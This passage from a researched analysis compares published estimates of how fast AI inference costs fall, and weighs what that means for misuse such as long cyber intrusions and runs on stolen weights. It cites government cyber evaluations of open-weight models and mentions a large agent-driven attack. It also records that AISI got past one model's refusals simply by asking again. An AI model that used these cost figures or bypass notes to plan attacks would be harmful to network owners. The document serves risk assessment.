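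The best available evidence suggests that each one-point rise in the index does not yet raise productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points over the period that Cunningham and colleagues consider. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), whereas 15 per cent per point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

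Their paper gives a second way to estimate the same term, which bears more directly on inference budgets. Under some simplifying assumptions, the effect of better AI on research equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on inference and the exponent γ measures how much extra inference a better model is worth. Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more point on the index is worth about as much as 16 to 35 per cent more inference. For γ × S to reach 0.15, inference would have to take between half and all of the research budget.

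No laboratory publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have been 1 per cent or less six months earlier, and it may still be far from half. But the formula can't settle the question, because it assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently and relies on an old estimate of γ.

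In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers add that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. They say a shortage of data, training compute, inference or experiments could end an acceleration early, but they can't rule out a fast and lasting one.

### When one idea is enough

Research can sometimes advance through occasional successes. The NanoGPT contest produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training that many developers now use. Once someone has found such a method, every later training run can benefit. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

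Some mathematical results have cost even less. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, collected reactions to one set of them, including from an OpenAI researcher who expected "an avalanche". OpenAI reportedly put the cost at about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result, apparently without saying whether this included failed attempts. If the failures cost 50 times as much as the successes, the full cost per result would be about $10,000, similar to the upper limit for Astra on the Erdős problems.

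A small group with stolen weights might therefore make a valuable discovery, even though it couldn't run an automated laboratory. It would still have to recognise the discovery among many failures. The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and a method that speeds up a small model may not speed up a large one. Testing the method at full scale would again require many chips.

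### Misuse that resembles research

Some misuse also takes long, continuous work. An intruder may want to stay inside a network for months, adapting whenever the defenders change something. At the MirrorCode rates, running an agent for 30 days costs between $4,100 and $12,900, which many criminal groups could pay. A spy agency that wants to keep one agent in each of 100 networks all year would need $5 million to $16 million. Like a laboratory, the agency would need a steady supply of successes, but most states could easily afford this.

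The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that an intrusion can involve agents on the scale of a research programme. Running all of its roughly 700 agents continuously at the MirrorCode rates would have cost about $96,000 to $300,000 a day. However, an AI company's evaluation supplied the computing, so the attack is not evidence that an ordinary criminal could pay for a similar one.

Designing a novel weapon is even closer to research, because it may require hundreds of correct intermediate results that are slow to check. But AI developers run both their agents and their experiments on chips, so a chip shortage limits both. A weapons programme has to test its designs in a laboratory, so the same shortage would slow only its desk work.

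## How quickly an expensive capability becomes cheap

A price of $1 million per success keeps nearly everyone out today, but that protection will last only if the price stays high. Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long inference costs will remain a burden.

### Costs that recur and costs that fall

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer output. Users have to pay for that output on every task, so he expects the expense to persist.

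Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new and difficult tasks are expensive when a model first manages them, but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a complex piece of software that first cost $50,000 to build with AI would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord studied only models that were the best available at their release, so his figures do not measure how much the cost of the same work fell afterwards.

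Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much additional reinforcement learning improves a model. Ord compared two curves in OpenAI's announcement of o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Matching the 60-point gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and that better training methods can more than double the slope of the training curve. The disagreement matters mostly for the cost of future abilities, since existing ones can get cheaper whoever is right.

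*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold. A misuser who needs only a fixed level of ability can wait for its price to fall, but one who needs the best model, perhaps because the target's defences keep improving, may face rising costs.

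### How the same result gets cheaper

Developers can train a small model on the written reasoning of a larger one (*distillation*), so that it does some of the same work with less computation per token. They can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. To get about 27 per cent of FrontierMath right, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell roughly threefold over eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

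Better serving software lowers the cost of each token. A chip spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. In a simplified calculation for a rack of 72 chips, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the cost per token keeps falling until about 870 people share the rack. *Speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one step, increases total output 1.6- to 2-fold.

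A provider's prices may understate the cost to a thief who runs one conversation on a private copy of a model, because the thief gets little benefit from sharing each reading of the model's weights across conversations. Someone who runs hundreds of attempts in parallel can share the readings among them.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each cause contributes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight models. Many companies can sell the same open-weight model, which leaves little room for a markup, so the difference probably reflects falling profit margins on closed models. The team also assumes that hardware of a given performance gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, which makes inference 1.4 times cheaper. The remaining 3.2-fold comes from better models and software:

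5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (models and software)

Much of that last gain requires a newer model. Customers of commercial models also have to switch to newer ones to pay less, because providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that individual models' list prices fell only about 7 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

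### From 1.7-fold to 73-fold a year

Published estimates of the decline differ greatly. The oldest one cited here is in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI published a newer one in September 2026.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Price per token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of benchmarks at a given score | 73-fold (median) |
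| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Cost of a task at a given level of performance | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Cost of running one benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, 2025–2026 | Price per token, adjusted for the ability of the models on sale | 1.7-fold |

The price per token doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model may have a low price per token and still cost more per answer because it writes so much. Epoch AI now considers its oldest estimate poor evidence, both for this reason and because developers may have trained their models towards the benchmarks used in that estimate.

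Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, but his result depends heavily on how he combines different levels of ability. His median rate is 73-fold. When he gives more weight to the levels with the most precise trends, the rate becomes 32,000-fold, largely because the trend for one level starts with the extremely expensive o1. Without that level, the weighted rate is 27-fold.

Zhu's index falls much more slowly than the other estimates, partly because it averages over all the models on sale, while they track the lowest price of reaching a given score. But even the lowest price per token among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year. Prices had fallen faster in earlier years, and that level of ability was no longer new. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

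Prices for completed work would be more useful here, but they are harder to obtain. Zhu's first version, from August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The revised data are compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch AI based its 13-fold estimate, so they can't refute that estimate.

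### Short tests and long tasks

Benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly useful work gets cheaper. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Zhu found that six of nine benchmarks gave unexpected results for models from different years, as would happen if some models had been trained on the questions. When Zhu excluded those six, one version of the index fell 32 per cent a year instead of 59 per cent, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

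The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared a cheap open-weight model with a more expensive closed one in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Repairs to public software | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% |

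Judged only by the science questions, GLM-5.2 offered the same ability for less money, but it did much worse on the rewriting test. That test is not public, so developers could not easily train for it.

Shorter reasoning may also save less money on long tasks. *The Harness Effect* (2026) notes that agents in commercial use often read about 100 tokens for each one they write. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up about half the cost of coding runs at the prices of the open-weight model Kimi K3. Halving the output would directly save about a quarter of the bill, plus any savings from reading a shorter history.

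A low cost may also mean that the agent gave up early. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports an average of $8.46 per data-analysis task for GPT-6 Astra and at most 5.5 cents for a GLM model. When it groups models by behaviour, those that investigated thoroughly cost $1.97 per task, while those that stopped early cost 15 cents. A price comparison is informative only if the cheaper run produces an equally good result.

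The evidence on software work is thin. Gundlach and colleagues have only 13 data points on the cheapest models for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. They estimate that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but the data are also compatible with prices rising by half or falling 32-fold.

### Open-weight models on AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These matches held with a larger set of tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

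On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain such a long task. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

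| Model | 100-million-token run | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, each pair on tasks that both models solved every time, so it leaves out tasks that the cheaper model sometimes fails. All these costs use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual bills may differ.

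V4-Pro was by far the cheapest, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it was released. A user could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but that helps only if some of those runs succeed. Claude Mythos Preview may cost about $1,300 per completed attack, and V4-Pro would match that if it completed one run in 1,100. AISI ran each model ten times, which is too few to detect such a low rate. On a real network, hundreds of failures would probably also alert the defenders.

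GLM-5.2's results suggest that costs fall at very different rates depending on the task. On reliably solved tasks, it cost 2.5 times less than a model four months older, which is about a 15-fold fall a year. On the range, it matched a model almost seven months older and cost 1.8 times less per run, which is about a threefold fall a year. Comparisons between single models are crude, and the gap also reflects what each company chooses to charge. Still, these comparisons suggest that long attacks may be getting cheaper much more slowly than short tasks.

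AISI did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do. Safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

The strongest open-weight model in these government tests is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It appeared on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The results below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench asks a model to turn each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack.

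| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The gap was widest on the most serious attacks. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that AISI saw do so. The best closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent, so the cost per success is very uncertain. But that cost is no longer clearly prohibitive, at least for attacks on a small, undefended network that the attacker can already access.

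Few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3 privately, but many could rent it for a day. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes, which would need at least eight of the chips in Epoch AI's rack. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a ten-hour run on eight chips costs $240.

Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far in cyber work. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this would pass on general skill but little hacking skill, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to cheap ones. But the allegation is unproven, and difficult attacks may simply require a stronger model.

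### What an $85 run may cost in two years

If a result costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C / r^t after t years. At Epoch AI's rates of 5 to 10 times a year, an $85 run would cost $8.50 to $17 after one year and $0.85 to $3.40 after two. The table shows the cost of the same run at other published rates. The last column gives the number of years until a success that costs $1 million today would cost $5,000, which is log 200 / log r.

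| Yearly fall | $85 run after one year | After two years | Years until $1 million becomes $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $51 | $31 | 10.4 |
| 5-fold | $17 | $3.40 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | $8.50 | $0.85 | 2.3 |
| 13-fold | $6.50 | $0.50 | 2.1 |
| 73-fold | $1.20 | $0.02 | 1.2 |

How fast costs fall hardly matters to someone who needs one run, because $85 is already affordable. If a success costs $1 million, though, the rate determines whether the price offers protection for about a year or for a decade. Leicht expects the relief to be brief, which fits every row except the first. That row tracks prices per token, so it may miss savings from using fewer tokens.

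### Why the fall may slow

The price of an ability may fall quickly only while the ability is new. If the difference between high and low scores in the study by Gundlach and colleagues reflects how an ability ages, the price may fall 10-fold in the first year and much less in the third. A buyer who assumed a constant rate of decline over two years would then expect too low a price.

A shortage of chips could also keep prices up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It expects large models to become more expensive if this continues, and long agent runs to be affected most. The leading Nvidia chips then installed could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second from 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million from 128,000-token prompts. These are rough estimates, because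 nobody outside the companies knows which models meet current demand.

Later figures from Epoch AI show capacity for agent work growing 4.6-fold in a year, which is faster but still below that estimate of demand. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which fits a shortage, although the interval also allows a moderate decline. Epoch AI expects smaller models to take over much of today's work, so everyday users might not lose any ability. If prices tripled, an $85 run would cost $255, so a shortage would be a much greater obstacle to someone who needs thousands of runs than to someone who needs one.

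Small models may also be limited in what they can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites research which found that models below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. Advanced hacking could well be one of these rare tasks. So far the limit hasn't prevented rapid progress on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card have caught up with the frontier within a year. But Kimi K3's size suggests that difficult attacks may need much larger models for some time.

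Targets may become harder to attack while a capability gets cheaper. AISI describes the lag between the best models and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders use it to repair the flaws that today's best models can find, an agent with the same ability will be cheap in 2028 but will break into fewer networks. An attacker would then need a newer model, and the best models have been getting more expensive. The repairs don't protect organisations that don't install them, and they don't prevent every kind of misuse, because instructions for a known weapon still work when better models appear.
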